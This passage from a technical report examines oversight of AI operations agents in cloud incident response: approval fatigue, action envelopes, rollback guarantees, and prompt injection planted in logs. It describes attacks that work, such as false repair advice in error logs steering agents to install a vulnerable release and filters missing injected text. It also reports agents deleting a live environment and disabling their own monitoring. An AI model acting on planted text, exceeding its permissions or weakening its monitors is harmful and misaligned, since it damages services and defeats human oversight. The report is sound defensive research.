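The fourth failure occurs when the reviewer stops paying close attention to what she approves, even though the earlier safeguards still work. Suppose an engineer receives her thirtieth request of the night at 3 a.m. The previous 29 were fine, so she approves this one without noticing that it covers all 40 servers instead of one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

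The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which is about the company's programming agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

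Anthropic published these results to support replacing most such requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial project where nothing of their own was at risk, so engineers working on a live payment service would probably be more careful. But the gap between the testers and the check is very wide, and the testers caught only six commands that the check had let through. Adding their approval to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

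Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of harmful actions even with the poorest display. But they made only 12 decisions, had no other task, and half of the actions they reviewed were harmful. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to being on call.

Two other studies found that people often approved actions they should have questioned. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 96 of 238 requests (40.3%) for actions that went beyond the agent's task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not give users enough information. For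 example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

In the experiment on user-written policies, standing rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking them each time, in an initial sample of 94 people. Such rules may reduce the number of requests, but people seem to find it hard to foresee what an agent will try.

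Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions looks more promising. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests for single commands but reject 39% of the plans its agent presents. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. In the shop, the engineer should therefore approve one complete rollback plan per incident rather than each of its 40 server changes. The automatic gates should run first, so that she sees only proposals that have passed them.

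Bilal and colleagues add that the record should show whether each proposal was accepted, amended, rejected or overridden, and whether someone used an emergency bypass. If a team sees 200 acceptances in a row, each within four seconds, its reviewers may be approving proposals without checking them. The request also needs to reach someone who understands the affected system. If a rollback affects the payment database, an engineer from the checkout team may not know enough to refuse it. Nearly all the measured evidence comes from programming and office work, and Bilal and colleagues found no long-term study of how people supervise an operations agent.

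### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed after engineers let Kiro, the company's own AI programming agent, make changes. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that such tools received the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person.

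Amazon disputes much of this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson called the event brief in a reply to Reuters, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried. Amazon's own post does not give a duration or address the reported deletion.

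The two sides also disagree about a second incident. The Financial Times linked an earlier outage to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

The accounts of the December event conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". That is an access problem, as Amazon maintains, but it is also how an agent can get more authority than its owners intended, as happened at PocketOS. Neither account establishes whether the engineer approved the deletion. If so, Kiro was working as a planner-executor with a weak approval step; if not, it had the authority of a closed-loop controller.

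Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, among other safeguards. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported a similar requirement in March 2026 for the company's retail business, which had suffered its own outages. A second reviewer could well catch a plan to delete a live environment, particularly if the request states that consequence plainly, but review becomes less reliable as requests pile up. Leaving deletion off the agent's list of execute tools, and giving the agent its own narrow role instead of the engineer's, would work equally well however many requests there were.

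## Closed-loop controller: acting without a human decision each time

A closed-loop controller acts immediately, whereas a planner-executor has to wait while an engineer reads its plan. The controller stays within an action envelope that people set beforehand, and after acting it checks for itself whether the service has recovered.

Speed is the main reason to let a controller act without approval each time. If payment fails at 03:00, the engineer on call may need ten minutes to wake up, log in and read a proposal. Malik reports that when his agents for Azure's network handled incidents alone, resolution took minutes instead of hours. But a controller also makes mistakes at that speed and can repeat them before anyone looks. Bilal and colleagues would judge a controller by how stable the system stays over a long run of faults and changes, because a controller can handle one incident well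 and still do harm overall.

### The action envelope

A rule such as "may restart checkout" is too vague to confine an agent. It leaves open how many copies the agent may restart at once, how often, on what evidence, and when it must give up. Suppose the shop's checkout service runs as ten replicas, identical copies that share the traffic. Its envelope might look like this:

| Part of the envelope | Setting for checkout |
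|---|---|
| Actions | Restart a replica; switch off a feature flag from an approved list |
| Targets | The ten checkout replicas and their flags; never a database |
| Trigger | Slow responses for five minutes, confirmed by two separate sources |
| Simultaneous actions | One replica out of service at a time, including any that people or other programs have removed |
| Rate | Four restarts an hour; two restarts of the same replica in a day |
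| Recovery check | 99.9% of requests within 300 ms again, ten minutes after the action |
| Handover | After two failed attempts, or when a necessary reading is missing |

Software outside the agent has to enforce every row. The gates on a planner-executor's changes still apply, except for human approval. The agent can still draft a proposal for anything beyond the envelope and send it to a person.

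### How restarts can cause an outage

The limit on simultaneous actions follows from a short calculation. Suppose the ten replicas carry as much traffic as eight could handle at full capacity. Each is then 80% busy. If N is the number of working replicas, L the load measured in replicas, and k the number the controller takes out, the rest run at

utilisation = L / (N − k) = 8 / (10 − k)

Response times rise much faster than utilisation. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average response time is s / (1 − utilisation), where s is the time a request takes on an idle replica. The last column below assumes s is 20 milliseconds.

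| Replicas restarting | Utilisation of the others | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100 ms |
| 1 | 89% | 180 ms |
| 2 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 3 | 114% | Grows without limit, and faster |

Suppose the controller restarts any replica that averages more than 150 ms. When it restarts a faulty replica, the nine healthy ones slow down to 180 ms, so all nine qualify for a restart. If the controller restarts one of them, the remaining eight have no spare capacity and checkout fails. Each restart slows the other replicas enough to trigger the next one, so the controller causes the outage it was meant to prevent. Real services also slow down sharply as they approach full capacity, though they don't follow the textbook model exactly.

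To find a safe limit, the team first chooses the highest utilisation it will accept, u_max. The condition L / (N − k) ≤ u_max then gives

k ≤ N − L / u_max

With a ceiling of 90%, k can be at most 10 − 8/0.9 = 1.11, so the controller may restart one replica at a time. With a ceiling of 85%, k can be at most 0.59, so the controller must add a replica before it restarts any.

The load also changes during an incident. If impatient customers reload the page and add 10% to the traffic, L rises to 8.8 and the 90% ceiling gives 10 − 9.78 = 0.22, which allows no restarts. A crashed replica has a similar effect because it reduces N to 9. A limit calculated under light load will be too high during an incident, so the gate has to recalculate it from current readings before each action.

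A limit on simultaneous restarts also implies a limit on their rate. If a restarted replica needs three minutes before it carries its full share of the load, a controller that restarts one every minute has three out of service at once, even though each command restarts only one. To keep no more than one replica out at a time, the controller must leave at least three minutes between restarts, and it should wait for each replica to pass a health check before restarting the next.

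### Failures that are harder to notice

A controller can keep a service running while a fault gets worse. Suppose the new payment release fills a server's memory in two hours, and the controller restarts each of the 40 payment servers just before that happens. Each of the 480 restarts a day clears its alert and is logged as a success, so nobody looks for the leak. Each restart also erases the memory contents that a developer would need to find it. When traffic doubles before Christmas, memory fills in an hour. The controller then needs 960 restarts a day and reaches its rate limit during the busiest week of the year.

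The agent can also collide with other automation, since most platforms already run several controllers. Zhao and colleagues describe how built-in controllers on Kubernetes keep returning the system to its declared settings, while autoscalers change the number of running copies. Suppose the shop's agent adds two copies directly and an autoscaler set to ten removes them. Checkout slows down and the agent adds them again, even though both programs are working as designed. The agent should change the declared setting instead, or leave scaling to the autoscaler. Locks can prevent some collisions, but only among programs that check them.

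Rollback may also fail, or succeed and still do damage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the "Intervening Pull Request Problem": when dozens of changes have gone out since the last good version, returning to that version also removes the bug fixes and security patches among them. They expect this to get worse as AI increases the volume of code, and they prefer feature flags that disable only the faulty part, or a new patch that AI writes and deploys quickly. The flag is the better choice for a closed-loop controller, because a patch written during the incident is barely tested and, if it fails, leaves the controller with a second fault to fix.

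Slow drift causes no single incident, so people rarely review it. Bilal and colleagues measure drift as the distance between the declared state of a system and its actual state:

Δ_t = d(x_t desired, x_t realised)

A simple measure of drift is the number of settings that differ. If a controller makes three temporary adjustments a week and removes two, it leaves 52 unexplained settings after a year. The envelope can also become outdated. Restarting one replica was safe at a load of eight, but if business growth raises the load to nine, the same permitted restart puts the remaining replicas at 100% of capacity, even though nobody has changed the controller.

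### Google's AI Operator and Actuation Agent

Google splits the work of a controller between two systems. AI Operator is the first to respond to a production alert. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents, and chooses a remedy. A separate Actuation Agent then decides whether the remedy may go ahead. AI Operator may act alone only on minor incidents.

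After acting, AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert clears, it finishes; otherwise, it investigates again and looks for another remedy. The on-call engineer can follow each step and redirect the investigation. At least as Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it, this loop has a weakness. It treats a cleared alert as the end of the incident, but a restart can clear the alert for a memory leak without fixing the leak.

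AI Operator cannot run its own scripts on live systems. It sends a request to the Actuation Agent, which offers a filtered list of tools and turns the request into an exact plan. Before anything changes, the Actuation Agent carries out pre-flight checks:

- It runs the change as a dry run.
- It checks that the action addresses an open incident.
- It looks for other actions in progress that could conflict.
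- For an action such as draining traffic from a location, it confirms that enough capacity remains elsewhere and applies a rate limit across all callers.

These checks are fixed software rules, despite the word "agent" in the name, and they apply equally to requests from people. The last check addresses the replica problem because it covers the whole system, while the agent requesting to drain a location may examine only that location.

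The Actuation Agent can also withdraw permission for a single action. If AI Operator asks to act alone and the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, the request automatically goes to an engineer for approval. Google's risk assessment accounts for deployments in progress, the remaining error budget, other incidents and the time of day. Draining a location might be harmless at night but dangerous during a regional peak, and an envelope with fixed settings would apply the same limits to both.

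Engineers also have what Google calls a "Red Button", which can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw permission to act alone across all of Google's systems. A pause can leave a change half finished. If the controller has stopped one replica but not yet started its replacement, pausing then leaves checkout short of capacity. For each action, the team should decide beforehand whether a stop means finishing the action, undoing it or holding it where it is.

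AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Google publishes no figures for how often it succeeded or did harm. Malik reports that his system at Microsoft resolved more than 90% of well-understood failures on its own, and that fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, none of which visibly affected customers. He doesn't say how many failures or repairs these rates are based on. If 5% of repairs were unnecessary, an agent that acts 400 times a month could take up to 20 unnecessary actions. That is tolerable for restarts with spare capacity but unacceptable for anything that deletes data.

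### STRATUS and its no-worse-than-before guarantee

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to guarantee that an agent leaves a system no worse than it found it. Their system has one agent each for detecting failures, diagnosing them, applying mitigations and undoing mitigations that don't work. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. Ordinary program logic determines which agent runs next.

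The guarantee depends on a severity score, μ. For a system in state s,

μ(s) = w₁·(alerts) + w₂·(broken service-level promises) + w₃·(unhealthy machines)

The weights are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. The mitigation agent works in transactions, a term borrowed from databases for a group of steps that takes effect completely or not at all:

1. It records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
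3. It compares severity before and after. If severity has not risen, the change stays. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Severity starts at some value b. Reading doesn't change it, a transaction that the system keeps leaves it no higher than before, and undoing a transaction restores the value it had before that transaction. Severity is therefore at most b after any number of transactions.

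This argument assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that every transaction has a limited length. Chen and colleagues enforce the first assumption with a lock, but it covers only their own agents, so autoscalers, engineers and customers can still change the system during a transaction. If traffic doubles while the agent is working, undo can restore the settings but not the earlier load, and severity may end up above b.

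To make undo exact, STRATUS records every change and reverses them in order. If an action has no matching undo, STRATUS refuses it or replaces it with one that does, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues accept that not everything can be undone perfectly, particularly changes to data inside applications and effects on outside systems. If the shop's agent triggers 3,000 confirmation emails, for example, it cannot recall them.

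The guarantee also doesn't limit severity during a transaction, even though customers experience it. In one example from the paper, severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, and the change stays. In another, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30 before the undo agent restores it to 15. In two of the examples, a service drops to zero running copies partway through. For checkout, that would be a complete outage, even if the final state were good. A team adopting this design would need to cap severity during each transaction as well as at the end.

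The score also excludes lost orders unless they raise an alert or break a service-level promise. With equal weights, clearing three alerts while breaking one promise counts as an improvement. A change with no effect on severity also passes the test as written, so useless changes can accumulate.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on emulated cloud systems, mainly with GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. It solved 9 of 13 mitigation problems on AIOpsLab, one of two benchmarks, while the next best agent solved 6. On the other, ITBench, it solved 9 of 18, or 50%, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. The most useful result comes from switching off parts of the system on AIOpsLab:

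| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| Further attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| Further attempts after undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s |

Retrying barely helped when each attempt started with the problems left by the previous one. Undoing failed attempts made retrying worthwhile, although customers would still have waited an average of 812 seconds, or more than 13 minutes. A stronger model would probably need fewer attempts, but there would still be good reason to undo the failed ones.

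The ITBench result is weaker than it looks because STRATUS succeeded in eight problems by restarting components. The test software did not recognise the restarted copies, so it stopped injecting the fault. Chen and colleagues say that restarting may not work on persistent faults such as a wrong setting. A benchmark can therefore count a restart as a success, even though restarting a live service can hide a memory leak.

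*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists reversible agent actions among current practices and finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. No controlled comparison in production has measured both recovery and harm for either of the two closed loops in Zhao and colleagues' survey.

### Narya's fifteen months in production

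The production evidence is much better for a controller with no language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, which protects virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. These are simulated computers that customers rent, and one physical machine hosts many of them. Narya predicts which physical machines will soon fail and acts before they do.

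Narya chooses from a short list of prepared actions. It can stop placing new customers on a suspect machine, move existing customers' workloads elsewhere while they keep running, reload the machine's operating system, send the machine for repair, or do nothing. Some choices combine several of these steps in a fixed order. The designers did not let Narya search for its own combinations because they judged the risk to customers too high.

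To learn which action works best for each type of predicted failure, Narya assigns machines to different actions at random and counts the interruptions that follow, including any on the machines that received the moved customers. Some experiments then switch to a bandit model, which gradually chooses the better action more often but keeps testing the others.

The experiments corrected several expert guesses. Engineers expected reloading the operating system to help with certain disk errors because a few offline tests had gone well. Narya tried it on 51 machines, and it never succeeded because the machines failed the preliminary checks. For another fault, the old policy forced the remaining customers off a machine after a waiting period. Returning the machine to normal service instead avoided about half of the interruptions linked to that fault.

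Levy and colleagues calculated that in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the targeted hardware failures by 26% compared with the earlier fixed rules. The monthly reductions were mostly between 20% and 40%. Perfect knowledge of the best action would have reduced interruptions by about 35% in March. Narya achieved its reduction with fairly poor predictions. About one in five of the machines it flagged was a false alarm, and it missed about half of the failures. The controller could tolerate those errors because its actions were mild, and moving a customer from a healthy machine usually causes only a brief pause.

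Even so, Narya needed several limits. It caps how many machines one rule can withdraw from the same cluster at once, for the same purpose as the limit on checkout restarts. It must also keep trying every permitted action in 5% to 10% of cases, depending on how many machines it flags each day. In simulations of the disk-error case without such safeguards, the model settled on a single action 27% of the time, and in 19% of those runs that action was the worst one.

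Narya also drifted in ways that nobody noticed at first. Some prediction rules went out of date and suddenly flagged many healthy machines. Another time, a team changed the format of some operating-system signals and Narya did not detect the change. In response, Levy and colleagues added separate software that looks for abnormal behaviour in Narya's inputs, predictions and actions. They also monitor customers' support tickets, and people still review the results, because a controller that counts only interruptions will miss other kinds of harm.

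A successor has run since 2024. In *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues credit it with over 36% fewer reboots but don't describe the comparison. The newer system covers more kinds of failure than its predecessor, with a similarly short list of actions. When it cannot move a customer's virtual machine, it sends the customer a request to do so, often with a deadline.

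Few organisations could copy Narya's method. Even on a very large cloud, its experiments took a median of about 30 days to identify the best action, and one took 140. A team with ten replicas might wait years for the same certainty, but it could copy the short list of mild actions, the cap on simultaneous withdrawals and the measurement of harm elsewhere.

### The controller's duties

Bilal and colleagues' contract for this level requires a strict envelope, automated rollback, continuous monitoring, a signed action log and periodic audits. The envelope comes first because the other requirements refer to it. A reviewer should be able to read the envelope in a few minutes and tell whether a given restart was allowed.

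Rate limits cap how often the agent acts, while a circuit breaker withdraws its authority to act when something looks wrong. Malik's system has a breaker for each type of incident and another that can switch all agents back to giving advice. Failed repairs are the obvious trigger, but the memory leak shows that repeated successful repairs also need a response. If the controller successfully restarts the same service 20 times in a day, it should open an urgent ticket about the cause. Stopping the restarts automatically could bring the service down, so a person should decide when to stop them.

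Monitors must be independent of the agent. They need evidence separate from the data that prompted the action, because a broken response-time metric could trigger an unnecessary restart and then wrongly confirm that it worked. STRATUS checks that the alert has cleared, that user requests succeed and that components are healthy. The shop could add a program that places a test order every minute. Monitors also need protection from the agent. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported that OpenAI had found agents weakening their own monitoring, so an operations agent should have no write access to its monitors, their settings or their alert rules. The controller should stop acting if the monitors no longer report.

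The team should practise each rollback regularly under realistic load, with recent data, and record how long it takes, because an untested rollback may not work when it is needed. The controller also needs instructions for when a rollback fails. Usually it should make no further changes and call a person, since an improvised second repair gives that person more to sort out.

The log should be digitally signed to reveal later alterations and stored where the agent cannot edit it. Each entry needs the trigger, the readings at that moment, the exact command, the result and the evidence of recovery. Google requires this record to be complete and unchangeable. An engineer who arrives at 03:40 can then see that the controller has restarted three replicas since 03:00, and avoid restarting a fourth.

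A periodic audit can reveal problems that individual incidents don't. The auditor, ideally someone who did not build the controller, can start with the actions the controller repeats most and ask what defect each may be hiding. The auditor can then compare the envelope's limits with current traffic and list the temporary changes still in place. The audit is needed even after a month without alerts, because a controller that suppresses symptoms can also keep alerts from firing.

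A controller's stop button has to work during an outage. If it depends on the same login service or network as checkout, it may fail when checkout does. Every on-call engineer should know where the button is and have the authority to use it. Teams should run drills at quiet times, partly to learn what happens when the controller's useful work stops. In the memory-leak example, payment servers would begin to run out of memory within two hours.

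### Engineers who no longer practise

When a controller hands over or somebody stops it, an engineer has to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation does the routine work and leaves people with the unusual cases, which demand more skill. But people lose skill without practice, and they have trouble watching attentively for something that rarely happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators seldom have to intervene.

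In the shop, a controller that handles 95% of incidents leaves the engineers with the hardest 5%. A new engineer may never have restarted a checkout replica by hand until she has to do it at night, during an incident the controller failed to resolve, on a system it has just changed.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree with the usual remedy of artificially preserving manual skills, which they call counterproductive when manual work cannot keep up with the scale of the systems. They think engineers should instead design safeguards, which includes setting limits for agents, preparing the data for testing them and governing their behaviour. This is persuasive for routine repairs, because engineers don't need to stay quick at a task that software does thousands of times a week, and an hour spent improving a capacity check may prevent more outages than an hour of practice.

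But Google's design still relies on people who can handle incidents. The Actuation Agent sends requests to an engineer when the risk is high or production looks abnormal, and Google intends the Red Button for catastrophic, complex outages. Both return control to people when the work is hardest. Google also builds its best test examples from experts' judgements and from records of how engineers resolved real incidents. If agents resolve nearly all incidents, fewer engineers will have the experience to judge the right response.

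Engineers who supervise the controller therefore still need practice doing the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. For one day a month, the shop could limit the controller to proposing actions and let engineers handle the incidents. It could also replay old outages in a test system, with the controller turned off and its last few actions already applied, so that engineers learn to take over partway through a repair.

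## False or hostile evidence and what it can cause at each level

An operations agent reads text that strangers can write. When a request to the shop fails, the error log usually records what the customer sent, because engineers may need it to find the fault. A made-up username or a web address that doesn't exist can therefore reach the agent alongside genuine error messages. The sender needs no password or access to the shop's systems. Tickets and runbooks carry the same risk if customers or suppliers can add to them. Bilal and colleagues list compromised evidence among the threats to operations agents.

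A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, so it may mistake repair advice inside a username for documentation, whereas an engineer would be suspicious of it.

### Planted text and falsified measurements

An attacker can plant text to steer the agent with a command, or with a false explanation and a suggested repair. A falsified measurement misrepresents the state of the service without giving the model any instructions, and an outsider can often produce one without tampering with the monitoring system.

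Suppose the shop has just rolled its payment service back from a faulty release to release 2.40, and the agent will undo the rollback if more than 1% of payments fail. Normally 8 of 4,000 payments a minute fail, or 0.2%. If an outsider submits 50 invalid payments a minute, 58 of 4,050 fail, or 1.4%, and the agent restores the faulty release. A filter for suspicious text would not catch this, because every reading is accurate.

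### One planted log entry at four levels

Suppose someone outside the shop leaves a false note in an order that fails, and payment's error log records it. The note looks like an engineer's advice: releases 2.39 to 2.41 slow payments down, and going back to 2.38 fixes this. Release 2.38 has a known security hole. When checkout slows at 14:15, the agent finds the note and accepts it as true.

| Level | What the agent does with the note | Worst direct result |
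|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Presents release 2.38 as the known fix | A misleading summary |
| Analyst | Blames all three newer releases | A wrong diagnosis that rules out 2.40, the safe choice |
| Planner-executor | Drafts a change to 2.38 | A harmful proposal that still needs approval |
| Closed-loop controller | Installs 2.38 | A live payment service with a security hole |

The agent makes the same mistake in every row, so the differences in damage come from its permissions. A more resistant model would make the mistake less often, but the worst result at each level would stay the same.

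The controller's recovery check would not catch this mistake. Release 2.38 has no memory leak, so checkout would recover, the alert would clear and the action log would record a success.

At the lower levels, people can still cause harm by acting on an agent's output, for example if the engineer installs version 2.38 on the copilot's advice. Read-only agents can also leak data. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (2026), Underhill reported that hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could make programming agents fetch sensitive information using a developer's permissions.

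### How often agents follow planted text

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a scenario close to the shop's. It gave eight models 42 cases based on five kinds of cloud records: application logs, error reports, build output, account activity, and logs from small on-demand programs. A planted command appeared in 32 of the cases, and the other ten were harmless. The models could read records and issue commands, but the test software intercepted every command before it took effect. Each model worked through each case five times, which gives 160 trials with planted commands per model for each set of instructions.

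| Model | Issued the planted command when allowed to fix problems | Issued any dangerous command when allowed to fix problems | Issued the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0.0% |
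| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |

The last column shows the effect of an instruction, because the models kept their command tools. Llama still used them in 30% of trials, and removing them would have reduced that figure to zero.

Recognising planted text did not always stop a model from acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in 72% of trials and never issued the planted command, but in 19.4% it issued dangerous commands of its own. It issued none in 50 trials on harmless cases, so the planted text probably influenced it. The evidence for such influence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.6, which issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless cases (18%) than on cases with planted text. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and issued the rest, which would have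 changed a live setting.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, without tools, as an assistant to security analysts. The study covered 48 combinations of attack, defence and task, each on 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious. Summarising was the most vulnerable task. With no defence, the most effective planted text corrupted 96% of summaries, mostly by making the model leave out the attack, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act. Limiting the model to prepared wording reduced this to 38%. The summaries rarely contained an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that looked only for that label would have missed nearly all of the failures.

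*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, reports that false explanations were more effective than blunt commands. The researchers attacked three demonstration applications from outside, with no inside knowledge, in 180 trials covering two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They planted text that gave a plausible cause and a harmful repair, such as installing an old version with a known flaw. The agents recommended or carried out that repair in 90% of trials. The attackers' own traffic also triggered the alert that started the investigation.

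Pasquini and colleagues then tried ten standard planted commands, three times each, on the combination of application, agent and model that had seemed easiest to attack. All failed, and the agent identified the text as malicious in about half of the trials. *LogJack* reports a similar contrast, in which GPT-4o resisted one obvious command in all five trials but issued another, disguised as a company procedure, in all five.

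The agents also made the false explanations more convincing, often by adding accurate details from their own investigation, such as the exact version of the web server. In the shop, a reviewer might see a proposal to install 2.38 that cites real memory readings and the real deployment time, with only the central claim invented.

Programming agents have the same weakness when they read error reports. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reported that the security firm Tenet had used false reports in Sentry, an error-tracking service, to hijack Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet's attacks succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests, and the agents ran the planted code even when told to ignore untrusted data. In *LogJack*, telling models not to make any repairs worked much better, perhaps because they don't then have to judge which text to trust.

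### Current models

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 are old, and stronger models have since replaced the Claude and Gemini versions in *LogJack*. The newest tests use general tool tasks instead of operations work.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven models on 100 such scenarios. A team of attacking agents could revise the planted text and try again, up to 320 times per scenario. An attack succeeded if the model made a specified tool call unrelated to its task. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios ended without a successful attack when the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote the text.

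| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The attacker's ability mattered too. When older Gemini models wrote the attack text, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in every scenario. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that making the model more resistant is probably not enough by itself.

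These conditions were harsh because the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model and the attacking agents could see how the target responded. Someone writing into the shop's logs usually wouldn't see the response, but could keep trying with almost no effort.

Claude models have done well in tests with fewer attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) described a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. Resistance depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability,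 so a buyer can't infer resistance from a high score on diagnosis.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) outlines a benchmark with text planted in the logs, events and tickets of a Kubernetes system, but leaves the measurements to future work. Until someone runs such a benchmark on current models, a team has to test its agent on its own kinds of records.

### Where filters failed

Some filters scan text for planted instructions before a model reads it. In *LogJack*, Shah ran the 32 planted commands through three of these filters. Microsoft's filter and an open-source one each caught one command, and Google's caught none. A fourth, from Amazon, did not inspect tool results. The filters did catch the same commands when the surrounding log format was removed, so they seem to have learned to recognize attacks in chats but not in logs.

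Pasquini and colleagues tested three filters on their false explanations. Two caught none, and the third caught 15% of them. Sentry responded to Tenet's report by blocking one string, which an attacker can reword.

The filters raised few false alarms, so running one does little harm. But an agent's level should not depend on it.

### Defences that level by level limit the harm

Each level needs the defences in its own row and in the rows above it.

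| Level | Added defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Treat telemetry as data | False measurements; fields that nobody knew outsiders could fill |
| Analyst | Cross-check independent signals | Signals that one outsider can influence together |
| Planner-executor | Typed tools; gates that ignore the agent's reasons | A harmful change that breaks no rule |
| Closed-loop controller | Loss of authority after suspicious evidence | Planted text that nobody recognises |

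**Treating telemetry as data** can begin with a note in the prompt that log contents are untrusted. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, marking each field as untrusted reduced the average success rate of attacks from 26.6% to 17.3%. Removing the outsider's text works better. Before the agent goes into service, Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, sends a harmless marker through every public input and records which log fields the marker reaches. A program then replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12" before the agent reads them. Each user keeps the same label, as with a copilot's redaction.

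None of the original attacks worked when the researchers repeated them against AIOpsShield. With no attack, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 test runs with the defence and 18 without it. The researchers did not design new attacks to get around the defence, and it does not protect fields that the marker never reached. AIOpsShield can also hide the real cause of a fault. If payment fails only for customers with an accent in their name, the agent will see only labels, and an engineer will have to look at the original log.

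The trust classes described for copilots need similar protection, because planted text can imitate a label. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The solution was to have the software around the model tie each result to the tool call that produced it. Labels must also survive when an agent condenses its notes. In another study the paper cites, 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system kept a claim but lost the restrictions on its use.

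Cross-checking two signals helps only if the same outsider could not have produced both. A flood of false requests can raise error counts, response times and failed request traces all at once, so their agreement is weak evidence. The shop's analyst can test the claim about release 2.40 against memory readings from the previous week, when 2.40 was running normally. It can check the falsified payment failures against the shop's own test orders. If customers' payments fail while test orders succeed, the agent should hand over to a person before it undoes the rollback.

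**Typed tools** limit what planted text can achieve. The models in *LogJack* could issue any command, so Shah notes that his results are an upper bound for agents with narrower tools. A tool that accepts only a release number cannot open a firewall or create an administrator account. It can still install a release with known security holes, such as 2.38, if that release is on the approved list, so a gate should check the number against a current record of vulnerable releases.

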